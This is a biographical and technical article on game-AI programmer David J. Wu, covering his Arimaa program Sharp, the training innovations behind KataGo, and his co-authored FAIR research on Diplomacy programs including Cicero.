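# The career of David J. Wu (lightvector), creator of KataGo and researcher at Meta FAIR

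## Education, the Arimaa program Sharp, and the turn to Go

David J. Wu is an American programmer and researcher who writes programs that play games. He is best known for two of them. Sharp was the first program to win a prize match against strong human players at Arimaa, a two-player board game played with a chess set and designed to be hard for computers. KataGo is an open-source program for Go. Online he goes by lightvector, a name that appears both in the author footnote of Wu's *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (2015) and on the GitHub account that holds KataGo's code. His career in outline:

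- 2008: a first version of Sharp enters the computer Arimaa tournament while Wu is a student.
- 2011: bachelor's degree in computer science from Harvard, with a thesis on Arimaa.
- 2015: Sharp wins the Arimaa Challenge; Wu by now works as a programmer in New York.
- 2017–2018: first neural networks and first Go program.
- 2019: first release of KataGo, and a paper on its training, during his time at the trading firm Jane Street.
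- 2021–2023: papers on Diplomacy, Hanabi and related games from FAIR, the AI research lab of Facebook (now Meta).
- 2026: KataGo is still in development, with a new release in August.

Automatic author profiles confuse him with another David J. Wu, a cryptographer at the University of Texas at Austin. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the games researcher separately as *David J. Wu 0002*, affiliated with Jane Street, Facebook AI Research and Meta AI Research.

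Wu is largely self-taught as a programmer. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, he recalls that his father introduced him to programming early, and that he already knew the first semester's material when he took a computer science course in high school. The teacher more or less left him alone. He wrote a fluid simulation, various other projects, and simple programs for obscure games. At Harvard he discovered Arimaa, and he graduated with an A.B. in 2011, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*, a page of the university's engineering school. (One interviewer calls him "Dr. Wu", but the bachelor's degree is the only one on record.)

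### Ranking moves in Arimaa

Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented Arimaa in 2002, after IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion. On each turn a player makes up to four steps, moving one piece or several. Stronger pieces can push, pull and freeze weaker ones, and a piece left undefended on one of four trap squares is captured. The first player to get a rabbit (the weakest piece) to the far row wins. In his undergraduate thesis, *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa* (2011), which David Parkes advised, Wu found that these steps allow about 16,000 distinct legal moves per turn in games between good players, compared with roughly 35 in chess and 250 in Go.

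Sharp, like the other strong Arimaa programs, nevertheless used alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs. The program looks ahead to a limited depth, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, and assumes that each side picks its best option. It saves work by no longer examining a move once it finds a reply that refutes it. If move A guarantees an even game, and the first answer examined to move B wins a horse for nothing, the program can skip the other 16,000 or so answers to B. The saving depends on examining good moves early. With *b* moves per turn and a depth of *d* turns, perfect ordering cuts the work from the order of *b*^*d* to *b*^(*d*/2), which for two turns of Arimaa means thousands of positions instead of hundreds of millions.

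The thesis tackled that ordering problem by learning to predict what experts would play. Wu described every legal move by yes-or-no features: what kind of piece went where, whether the move threatened a capture or allowed one, how the defence of each trap changed, how near the move was to the previous one. Each feature *i* has a positive weight γ*ᵢ*. The strength of a move is the product of its features' weights, and the predicted probability that an expert chooses the move is

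P(*m*) = γ(*m*) / [γ(*m*₁) + γ(*m*₂) + … + γ(*mₙ*)],

where the sum runs over all *n* legal moves. This is a generalized Bradley-Terry model. The basic version predicts which of two competitors will win from a strength assigned to each; the generalized one lets teams compete, many at a time. Here the features are the players, each move is a team, and the expert's choice is the winner.

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and the invented weights are 6 for capturing a horse, 2 for placing the elephant beside a trap, and 0.5 for leaving one's own piece open to capture.

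| Move (invented example) | Features | Strength | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | captures a horse; leaves a piece open to capture | 6 × 0.5 = 3 | 3/6 = 50% |
| B | elephant beside a trap | 2 | 2/6 ≈ 33% |
| C | elephant beside a trap; leaves a piece open to capture | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1/6 ≈ 17% |

Move A comes first despite its bad feature because the capture outweighs it. Wu chose the real weights to make the experts' recorded choices as probable as possible. Every weight starts at 1. The procedure then resets each in turn to the number of times experts chose a move with that feature, divided by the number of times they would be expected to choose one based only on those moves' other features. This avoids a weakness of simpler methods that treat features as independent, which can credit a feature just for appearing alongside good ones.

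Wu trained the model on 4,121 games from the Arimaa server and tested it on another 439. The full feature data would have taken up about a terabyte of memory, so he kept about one part in 600, discarding almost all the moves that experts had not played. The model still ranked the expert's move in the top 5 percent 89.4 percent of the time and first 12 percent of the time. The simpler naive Bayes classifier reached 76.5 and 4.4 percent with the full data.

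To test whether better prediction of expert moves also won more games, Wu played versions of Sharp against each other at five seconds a move. A version that used the learned move order without discarding any moves tied the unmodified program, with 80 wins each. When it also discarded all but the top 5 percent of moves at the start of the search, it won 111–49. With the same pruning but without the learned order, the program lost all 40 games. Wu estimated that the successful version discarded the best move about once in ten turns, but the extra search depth more than made up for it. He warned that the gain might shrink with longer thinking times and that games between versions of the same program can be misleading.

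He had less success with evaluating positions, the other half of the problem. His best automatically learned evaluation function won 74 of 200 games against Sharp's hand-written one at equal search depth, and he kept the hand-written version in Sharp.

### Sharp's contest record

Syed had offered a prize for a program that could beat human players at his game. Syed (2015) dates the original offer of $10,000 to 2003. Under the terms on the official page, *The Arimaa Challenge*, a program on ordinary hardware had to beat three selected human players, in at least three games against each, before the offer lapsed in 2020. The humans won every year from 2004 to 2014, and no program won more than three games.

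Sharp finished second in its first computer tournament, in 2008, behind David Fotland's program Bomb, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David J. Wu*. It then won the computer championship in 2011, 2014 and 2015, according to the organisers' pages (*The 2011 Arimaa World Computer Championship*, *The 2014 Arimaa World Computer Championship* and *The 2015 Arimaa World Computer Championship*). Under the 2014 and 2015 rules, the top two programs in the championship then competed for the right to play in the Arimaa Challenge against humans. Humans won the Challenge 8–1 in 2011 and 7–2 in 2014.

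In 2015, Wu mostly changed the search in Sharp, which contained no neural network. The learned ranking took about a tenth of a second per position, which was fast enough to use once at the start of the search but far too slow for the thousands of positions deeper in the tree. For those positions, Wu wrote code that directly generated the moves most likely to matter tactically. He tested it on expert games until about 3 percent of the legal moves captured about 97 percent of the difference, by Sharp's own evaluation, between playing the expert's move and passing. Sharp searched the remaining moves less deeply. By then it also did this with low-ranked moves at the start of the search, instead of discarding them. The new code gained 80 Elo points in self-play. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means odds of winning of about 3 to 1, and a lead of 400 points means about 10 to 1. A better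 rule for placing pieces near the opposing pieces they can dominate gained nearly as much as the new code. Wu estimated the year's total improvement at about 400 points.

In 2015, Sharp won all 18 of its games in the computer championship and a preliminary blitz tournament, then went 28–2 in screening matches against human players. In the Challenge, it had to win a best-of-three match against each of three defenders. Two of them, Mathew Brown and Jean Daligault, had finished first and third in that year's human championship (*The 2015 Arimaa World Championship*). Sharp clinched the Challenge by sweeping the first two rounds, as Slashdot's *Computer Beats Humans At Arimaa* (2015) reported. *The Arimaa Challenge* dates the win to April 18, and the final score after all nine games was 7–2. The prize had grown to $12,000, on condition that Wu submit a paper about the program to the International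 Computer Games Association, whose journal published the 2015 article.

Nine games are a small sample. A program exactly as strong as its opponents would win seven or more of nine about 9 percent of the time, and would win all three best-of-three matches one time in eight. It would win the first six games only one time in 64, but picking out the best run after the event overstates the evidence. The screening matches make luck a much less likely explanation of the whole year, though they are weaker evidence about the very best players. The match met the terms of the prize and makes Sharp a probable favourite over the defenders, but it doesn't show by how much. Wu thought that "likely some luck was necessary", and called the program competitive or favoured against the top humans, but not "unambiguously dominant". That summer he thought a team of human players was more likely to win an exhibition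 game at a week per move.

### The move to Go

Wu had played Go on and off since his school years, eventually reaching about 3 dan as an amateur, but as a young programmer he avoided both computer chess and computer Go because many people were already working on them. "I didn't want to write the n-plus-first chess bot," he told Go Magic.

Wu had followed research on computer Go since 2006 and 2007, when a new search method raised Go programs from beginner level to that of good amateurs. He took the idea of treating an expert's move as the winner of a contest between teams of features from Rémi Coulom's work on Go. But he first trained a neural network around 2017 and wrote his first Go program in 2017 and 2018, as he recalled in an interview with the Chinese Go platform Yike, *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身* (2020). Chessprogramming wiki lists a message consistent with those dates, which Wu sent to the Computer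 Go mailing list on August 18, 2017, with the subject "Neural nets for Go - chain pooling?". He told Yike that he usually learns a new area of computer science by building something in it, and that the project that became KataGo was his way of learning this one.

### Policy, value and self-play

The approach he adopted follows AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Like Sharp, it ranks moves and evaluates positions, but it does both with one neural network. The network takes a board position as input and has two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, higher for moves that look better, much as the Bradley-Terry model did. The value estimates who is likely to win, which Sharp did with thousands of lines of hand-written code.

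Monte Carlo tree search builds on these outputs by repeatedly extending the most promising lines of play. In each step, called a playout, the program starts from the current position, follows moves through the tree it has built so far, adds one new position at the end, and evaluates that position with the network. It then includes the result in the average for every move along the path. If a move has had three playouts averaging a 60 percent chance of winning, and a fourth gives 40 percent, its average drops to 55 percent.

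At each point on the way down, programs of the AlphaZero type choose the move *a* with the highest total of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* · *P*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*)).

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* its policy probability, *n* the number of playouts it has had, *N* the total for all moves in the position, and *c* a constant. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and few playouts. It shrinks as a move receives more playouts, so a move with a high policy probability but poor results gets a smaller share of the search over time.

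The word "playout" comes from an older form of the method, in which the program finished each game with more or less random moves and counted who won. In 2011 Wu thought such methods were unlikely to succeed in Arimaa. Random moves quickly ruin an Arimaa position, and one earlier experiment with them had produced a higher value for an extra rabbit than for the elephant, because more rabbits meant more chances of reaching the goal by accident. A value network evaluates positions without random games, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

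Search makes the program stronger than its network alone, so self-play training uses search to improve the network. The program plays large numbers of games against itself, searching at every move. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy better matches the moves selected by search and its value better matches the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats. Training can begin with a network that plays at random and needs no human games.

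## KataGo at Jane Street: the training experiments of 2018 to 2020

In 2018, self-play training on the full Go board was too expensive for almost anyone outside a large company. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), AlphaZero's main run took about 41 years of processor time on 5,000 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Leela Zero, an open-source project that ran on volunteers' computers, had needed more than a year to reach the top level. Wu set out to get similar results from a few dozen GPUs, which his employer lent him.

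### Jane Street's part in the project

Wu worked at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. In a post on the firm's blog, published alongside the paper in February 2019, he called KataGo "a personal research project outside of work" that he had started about a year before. He could test many ideas with little computing power by training networks on existing games, but others needed a real self-play run, and he made those runs "with the help of Jane Street". The 2020 KataGo project page credits the firm with providing the computing power to train the program and to do many smaller test runs. Jane Street had some interest in the subject because it was exploring machine learning for its own models, and the paper lists Wu's Jane Street affiliation and work address.

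It is less clear when he joined the firm. A 2015 Harvard SEAS profile mentions his job in New York but doesn't name his employer. The Chessprogramming wiki, citing a 2015 article, says he worked in software development and research in the financial industry. Neither gives a start date. The paper lists him at Jane Street in February 2019, and Yike still described him as working there in the autumn of 2020.

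The name KataGo comes from *kata*, the Japanese word for a sequence of martial arts movements that a student practises alone. Wu told Yike that it seemed a fun name for a program that improves its form by practising against itself.

### More information from each game

Wu told Go Magic that so much room for improvement was left because DeepMind had deliberately kept AlphaZero plain, to show that the method worked without refinements. He thought refinements were "low-hanging fruit", although some people had concluded from AlphaZero that they were useless. Many of the refinements he tried worked.

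Several of them address the same imbalance between the training data for the policy and for the value. Every searched position in a self-play game gives the policy a detailed training target, the search's division of playouts among all the legal moves. The value gets only one independent result per game, a win or a loss, however long the game is, so it learns more slowly and from noisier data.

Shorter searches would give more games for the same computation, and so more results for the value. But a short search rarely departs from what the policy already suggested, so the policy would learn little from it. Wu's compromise, *playout cap randomization*, was to search properly on a random quarter of the turns and quickly on the rest. Early in training, a full search had 600 playouts and a quick one at most 100. The average was therefore

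0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 playouts per move.

Later in the longer run of June 2019, the limits rose to 1,000 and 200, for an average of 400. These averages are slight overestimates because a quick search could reuse part of the previous turn's tree.

A 200-move game takes 120,000 playouts when every move gets 600, but 45,000 with the mixture of full and shorter searches, so eight games now use as much computation as three did. The value is therefore trained on eight game results instead of three. The policy is trained only on fully searched turns, so it gets 400 positions from the eight games, compared with 600 from the three. Full searches still use two-thirds of the computation.

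Wu also trained the network on more information from each finished game. Besides the winner, KataGo's network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end and by how many points the game will be won. In Go, these together determine the winner. Suppose the network predicts that a group of stones is safe, but the opponent captures it and wins the game. The loss alone doesn't show which of the position's many features was responsible, but the ownership target identifies the captured stones.

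For each point, the network outputs a number *ô* between −1 (certainly the opponent's) and 1 (certainly the player's own). If the point ends up the player's own, the error is −log((1 + *ô*)/2); if it ends up the opponent's, the error is −log((1 − *ô*)/2). An output of 0.8 means a 90 percent chance that the point ends up the player's own. The error is then about 0.1 if it does and 2.3 if it ends up the opponent's. Training minimizes the sum of all such errors, and Wu weighted the ownership errors so that their average over the board counts as much as the error in predicting who won.

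Another output predicts the opponent's reply on the next turn. Its only purpose is to make the network learn more from the same positions, and KataGo never uses it in play. Wu gave it 0.15 times the weight of the policy itself. Earlier researchers had used both this prediction and the ownership target to train Go networks on recorded games, and Wu applied them to self-play.

The score prediction also changed how the program plays. AlphaZero's search cares only about winning, so when it is far behind, every move looks equally lost and its play falls apart. KataGo's search adds a small reward for points:

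*c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *B*),

where *x* is the final score difference, *x*₀ the difference the network expects at the start of the search, *B* the width of the board and *c* a constant, initially 0.5. On the full 19×19 board, finishing 10 points above expectation adds about 0.15, and finishing 100 points above adds only 0.44. By comparison, winning instead of losing is worth 2. The curve flattens so that the program takes easy points without gambling on huge ones. This made KataGo useful for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones and the stronger one has to play on from a bad position.

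### Exploring without learning bad moves

Self-play programs also need to try moves that the policy would overlook. AlphaZero does this by mixing random noise into the policy at the start of each search. Wu noticed that a good surprise often looks bad until the search has gone several moves deeper, and that noise alone might give it only a playout or two. He therefore required every move that had received any playout at all to get at least

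√(2 · *P* · *N*)

playouts, where *P* is its probability after the noise and *N* the total so far. A move with a probability of 2 percent in a search of 600 playouts would get about five.

Most random moves are bad, however, and the policy learns to imitate the division of playouts, so the forced playouts would teach it to consider bad moves. Wu's solution was *policy target pruning*. After the search, KataGo removes playouts that the ordinary search formula would not have chosen given the final evaluations. It removes no more from a move than the number it forced, and drops any move left with a single playout. Moves that turn out unexpectedly well keep their playouts, while the others are left out of the training data even though the search examined them.

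### Seeing the whole board

The remaining large change was to the network. AlphaZero used a convolutional network, in which each layer computes the values at a point from the 3×3 window around it in the previous layer. Information therefore travels one point per layer and takes 18 layers to cross the board. But a local decision in Go often depends on a distant part of the board. In a *ko*, for example, two players could capture the same single stone from each other forever, so the rules forbid recapturing at once. A player who wants to recapture must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and whether such a threat exists may depend on the opposite corner.

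At a few places in KataGo's network, *global pooling* computes the average and maximum of some intermediate values over the whole board and feeds the results back to every point. According to the KataGo project's history of its training runs, both global pooling and the ownership target came directly out of Wu's earlier experiments with networks trained on professional games.

Unlike AlphaZero's developers, Wu gave his network some precomputed facts about the position, such as how close a group is to capture and whether it is caught in a sequence it can't escape. KataGo still learned without human games. Wu also varied the rules and the board size during training, so one network could play on any board from 9×9 to 19×19.

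### The runs of 2019 and 2020

KataGo's first serious training run lasted a week in February 2019, used up to 35 of Nvidia's V100 GPUs, and produced 2.5 million games. Wu compared its successive networks with Leela Zero's in about 50,000 games. To compare how much computation the two programs used, he counted network evaluations and converted them to the equivalent number for one standard network size.

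| Approximate strength on good hardware | KataGo, billions of evaluations | Leela Zero, billions of evaluations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong club player | 0.56 | 46 | 82 |
| Top amateur | 2.5 | 85 | 34 |
| Strong professional or better | 30 | 157 | 5 |

The paired networks are only close in strength; in the middle row, KataGo's was about 50 Elo points weaker. The saving in computation shrank sharply as KataGo improved, and "about 5 times" applies only to the end of the run. Wu, who had to reconstruct Leela Zero's computation from its public training data, called the figure a very rough estimate. In a separate match with much longer searches, KataGo's final network won 226 of 500 games against the Leela Zero network in the last row, confirming that KataGo's was slightly weaker.

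In May and June 2019, after fixing some major bugs and choosing better settings, Wu ran the training again from scratch on at most 28 V100 GPUs. The new run passed the old one after about three and a half days and stopped after 19 days, at or slightly above the strength of ELF OpenGo. It used at most 532 GPU-days, compared with roughly 28,000 for ELF, which trained on 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. This is the 50-fold reduction given in the revised paper.

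The 5 and the 50 measure different things. The February figure compares KataGo with Leela Zero, and the June figure compares a better version of KataGo with ELF, at a higher level of play. The June run was at least twice as efficient as the February one, judging by how fast it overtook it. Doubling the February figure would put its advantage over Leela Zero at very roughly 10. The remaining factor of about 5 would then mean that ELF cost more than Leela Zero for similar strength, at least on these estimates. They probably flatter Leela Zero, which began at some point to train on games generated by ELF's network, and Wu did not count the cost of those games. He also measured the saving over ELF in GPU time, which depends on how well each team's software used its hardware. (The figure varies in retelling: on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Eric Jang, who comes from robotics, remembered a reduction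 of 40 times.)

A third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, used about 46 GPUs for most of its five months of training. It surpassed the June 2019 network in 12 to 14 days. At equal numbers of playouts, its final network of the same size was 737 Elo points stronger than the June 2019 network, and its strongest network was about 1,000 points stronger. The strongest network gained about 230 of those points in the last 12 days, when Wu twice reduced the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network. He had also spent the last 40 days trying out some data from outside the self-play games, with mixed results, but attributed the late gain to the learning rate. According to the project's notes, Elo differences this large, measured mostly between related versions of the same program, don't translate exactly into results against other opponents.

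### How much each technique contributed

For the revised paper, Wu tested which ideas were responsible for the 50-fold reduction in computation. He trained KataGo several more times, leaving out one component each time, and estimated how much more computation each version needed to reach the same strength.

| Component left out | Computation needed, relative to full version |
|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1.65 |
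| Global pooling | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1.25 |

The product of these six factors is about 9.1. The four techniques that don't depend on the rules of Go (global pooling, playout cap randomization, predicting the opponent's reply, and forced playouts with pruning) contribute a factor of about 3.6, and the other two contribute about 2.6. This supports Wu's view that much of the gain could carry over to other games, though he didn't test that here.

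The product is an estimate rather than a measured total. Multiplying assumes that the techniques work independently, but two of them, playout cap randomization and the ownership and score targets, partly address the same shortage of information about game results. Wu had also tuned the settings for the complete program, so a version with one part missing might have done better with different settings. In the February tests, for example, enlarging the pool of recent games used for training made up some of the loss from dropping playout cap randomization.

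The techniques' effects also depended on how long training ran. In the same February tests, removing global pooling sped up the earliest learning and only hurt later. The runs behind the table were much shorter than 19 days, and since several techniques became more useful as training went on, Wu thought 9.1 was probably too low. The gap between 9 and 50 is still only partly explained. Some of it may come from differences in software and hardware, but checking this would have required running ELF's or AlphaZero's training on the same machines, which was the expense Wu was trying to avoid.

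### Igo Hatsuyoron 120

Later in 2019 Wu tried the same training on a single Go problem, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection compiled by Inoue Dosetsu Inseki in 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. It fills the whole board and centres on a *hanezeki*, a formation in which more than a dozen stones can be captured in one move, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses the larger fight. Ordinary Go programs, including KataGo's June version, misjudged the problem almost completely because they had hardly ever encountered anything like it.

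Wu contacted Thomas Redecker, co-author of a website analysing the problem, and trained KataGo on the problem for a week with the same 28 GPUs, starting from the final June network. About 70 percent of the games started from the problem, mostly from positions in lines that human analysts or KataGo had explored. The rest were ordinary games, to preserve the program's general skill. Wu did not give KataGo the human verdicts on these positions. He also adjusted the *komi*, the points that White receives for moving second, to whatever KataGo currently considered fair. A single point could then decide the game, so the program had to find the best score and not just a win.

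KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising moves that people had found, one of the strangest only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best known human line had ended with Black ahead by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo predicted that White would win by 1 or 2. The margin was uncertain partly because KataGo did not yet support Japanese rules, under which the result can differ by a point.

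The analysis was strong but did not amount to a proof. In his post for Jane Street, Wu described the training as informal and noted that KataGo still badly misjudged a few lines, and in others needed tens of thousands of playouts before it settled on the right move. Early human study, including preliminary analysis by the professional player Michael Redmond, seemed to support the new moves. The experiment showed that training on examples could correct the program's blind spot in this position, though it took a week for this one problem. Wu left open whether there was a more general solution that needed less training.

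Volunteers then took over, training KataGo on the problem for months more and working through the results by hand. By February 2022, according to Wu's interviewer at Go Magic, about eleven months of training had produced a main line of 205 moves, with White ahead by one point. Wu said he had not followed every later development, and called it "their work, not mine".

### Why he published the code

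Wu released KataGo's code with the first paper, and explained why to Yike in 2020. After AlphaZero, he said, only large companies and mass volunteer projects could do this kind of research on a game as big as Go. He thought KataGo's code would let someone with one high-end gaming graphics card train a program from scratch to the level of a strong professional in a few months. Keeping the methods secret might make the best Go program slightly better, he said, but it would not help other small developers. Some developers working on other board games had already told him that playout cap randomization and the extra training targets helped in those games too.

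The interview followed a tournament in Fuzhou where KataGo finished ninth and missed the final rounds, while several programs built on it advanced. Wu thought that was great. "I don't care if it wins or is the top bot," he said. He hoped those teams would publish their improvements, and asked only that people be friendly and honest about using his work.

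## Research at Meta FAIR: Diplomacy and Hanabi

Wu next worked in New York at FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab. The November 2020 revision of his KataGo paper lists him at Jane Street. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), by Hu, Lerer and colleagues, lists him at FAIR. That paper first appeared in March 2021, but the copy with the FAIR affiliation is a revision from August. He therefore probably moved between November 2020 and March 2021, and almost certainly by August. The affiliations don't establish an exact start date, since authors can leave an old one in place or add a new one when they revise.

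At FAIR, Wu published only with co-authors, mostly on games in which a program has to cooperate with other players. His individual contributions are clear only where an author note describes them.

### Why Diplomacy is unlike Go

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 wins. Each turn, players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so attacks usually need support. As *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out, the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others. Players normally negotiate between turns, but in no-press Diplomacy they can't send messages and have to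 work out each other's intentions from the moves.

Many games end in a draw. In the papers, each player's score in a draw is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. If three survivors hold 14, 10 and 10 centres, the first scores 196/396, or about 49 percent, and the others score about 25 percent each. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 percent.

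In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play training can in principle approach a strategy that no opponent beats on average. That guarantee doesn't hold in games where players need to cooperate. Suppose France and Germany want to take a province together in Diplomacy. France can attack with German support, or Germany can attack with French support, and both plans work equally well. A program that always chooses the first plan coordinates perfectly with copies of itself but fails with partners who always choose the second, and more self-play would not reveal the problem.

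### Self-play without human data

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. Like KataGo, DORA has a policy and a value, but it looks only one turn ahead because KataGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, is unsound when players move simultaneously. The policy proposes a limited set of actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders for that player's units, and the value estimates how good the resulting positions are. The program then repeatedly shifts each player's probabilities towards the actions that would have done better against the others' choices. This approximates an equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Training moves the policy towards the equilibrium's probabilities and the value towards its expected results.

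The number of possible actions is an obstacle, since a player often has more than 10^20 in a turn. In one position from the paper, only two of Austria's actions would dislodge a crucial French unit, and choosing at random would produce one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore starts with actions that already look good and changes the orders of units around a randomly chosen place. If the best of these variations improves the result, DORA adds it to the candidates.

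In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the harder side. Its overall score was 87 percent, or 78 percent after a statistical correction for luck. However, a program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 90 percent of their games, or 86 percent when DORA also searched for extra candidate actions during play.

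In the seven-player game, DORA's results depended on which programs held the other six seats. A single copy of SearchBot, an earlier program based on human games, scored 1.1 percent among six copies of DORA, while a single DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0 percent, slightly less than an equal share. Two versions of DORA were also trained from different random starting points. One scored 3.2 percent among six copies of the other, which scored 7.5 percent with the roles reversed, apparently because each training run had produced different conventions.

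Starting from human play helped. A version that began with networks trained on human games, and kept using the human policy to propose actions during training, scored 36.3 percent among six SearchBots but only 3.2 percent among six DORAs. These results are strong evidence that self-play can lead to incompatible ways of playing, although the "human-like" players were all programs.

### Search that stays close to human play

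A program can also learn to imitate people directly, by predicting their moves from records of their games. Imitations usually play worse than the strong players they copy, because they don't plan ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with search. Their human-regularized search looks for the policy π that maximizes

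*U*(π) = Σ π(*a*) · *Q*(*a*) − λ · Σ π(*a*) · log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)].

The first sum is the policy's expected value, where *Q*(*a*) is the value of action *a*. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ, the policy learned from people, and is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ sets how strongly departures from human play are penalized. If the values *Q* are fixed, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(*a*) · e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

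Take an invented position with two moves. People choose A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6. Let λ be 0.1. Copying people gives an expected value of 0.52 and costs nothing. Always playing B gives 0.60, but the penalty is 0.1 × log(1/0.2), or about 0.16, which leaves 0.44. The best policy plays A about 60 percent of the time and B about 40 percent. Its expected value is 0.54 and its penalty about 0.01, for a total of 0.53. Other weights give other compromises:

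| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.01 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

In Diplomacy, players move simultaneously, so the value of an action depends on what the others do. The search therefore computes policies for all seven players over many rounds. In each round, it samples an action for each player and updates the average value of every action against those samples.

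According to the paper's author note, Wu was the primary researcher for its work on chess and Go and contributed to the direction, experiments and writing of the paper as a whole. In these games, ordinary Monte Carlo tree search already behaves much like human-regularized search if its policy comes from human games, with the constant *c* in the formula for choosing moves serving as λ. Earlier researchers, using a standard engine's settings, had found that search made a chess program worse at predicting human moves. With a better choice of *c*, 50 playouts raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2 to 54.3 percent for chess players rated 1900 to 1999, and from 57.8 to 58.5 percent for Go professionals. These gains were small but well outside the margin of error, and prediction got worse if *c* was too low. The network with search also won more than 85 percent of games against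 the same network without it. The team used KataGo to decide when the Go games were over and who had won.

In Diplomacy, search with a λ of 0.1 predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With a λ of 0.001, it slightly outscored search without a penalty and predicted people's orders better. DORA predicted only 29.1 percent of people's orders. None of these tests involved live human opponents, so they show that the program played like people in recorded games, but not how people would respond to it.

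### The tournament with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the new search inside self-play training. The human policy stayed fixed, so the program could improve without drifting away from it. They also replaced the single λ with a range of values, to represent a population in which some players follow human habits closely and others look harder for the best move. The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumes its opponents come from this population but uses a low λ for its own moves. Wu was one of six equal first authors and, according to the contributions note, worked mainly on reinforcement learning and infrastructure.

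The team then organized 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and all players were anonymous. The people knew that one of the seven was a program, but not which. They had five minutes per turn, and their hourly pay reduced the incentive to collude. Two versions of Diplodocus played 50 games each, as did DORA and BRBot, a program trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human players. The table compares their results with earlier tests against a mixture of programs. Ranks are by Elo among the 43 people and programs that played at least five games, and the ± figures are standard errors.

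| Player | Rank with people | Average score with people | Average score with programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 28% ± 1% |
| Highest-ranked human (13 games) | 2 | 25% ± 6% | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 13% ± 1% |

The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. This is good evidence that they played at expert level in this group, but not that they were better than the best people. Their lead over BRBot was clear in games among programs, but in this group it too was within the margin of error. DORA's score was close to an equal share, so self-play alone produced a roughly average player for this group, despite DORA's dominance among copies of itself.

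The contractor ended many of the tournament's first 80 or so games too early. But the results also had some support from three expert players, who reviewed games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

### Cicero

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues then worked on the full game, which includes negotiation. They presented their program, Cicero, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), which *Science* published online on November 22 and in print on December 9. Wu is one of its 26 authors and one of 14 marked as equal contributors. The contributions note lists him among 19 people who worked on Cicero's algorithms, code and experiments, and among those who wrote the paper, without specifying which parts were his.

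Cicero combines a language model with human-regularized search. The search starts from a prediction of what people would do given the board and the conversation. If England promises to withdraw a fleet, the predicted chance of a withdrawal rises, but the search also accounts for whether England would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero then chooses its own action, and the language model, which the team trained on about 12.9 million messages from human games, writes messages that fit the planned moves. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or reveal too much.

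Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8 percent, which put it in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. It ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The paper emphasizes that Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4 percent, a figure that follows from Cicero's own average because the seven scores in each game add up to 100 percent.

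The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but the players didn't know that these games included a program. None of their in-game messages suggested that they had noticed. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, which the team thought helped hide Cicero's occasional mistakes.

### Hanabi

Wu also worked on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours or numbers. The team tries to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Under the rules used in these experiments, three wrong plays reduce the score to zero.

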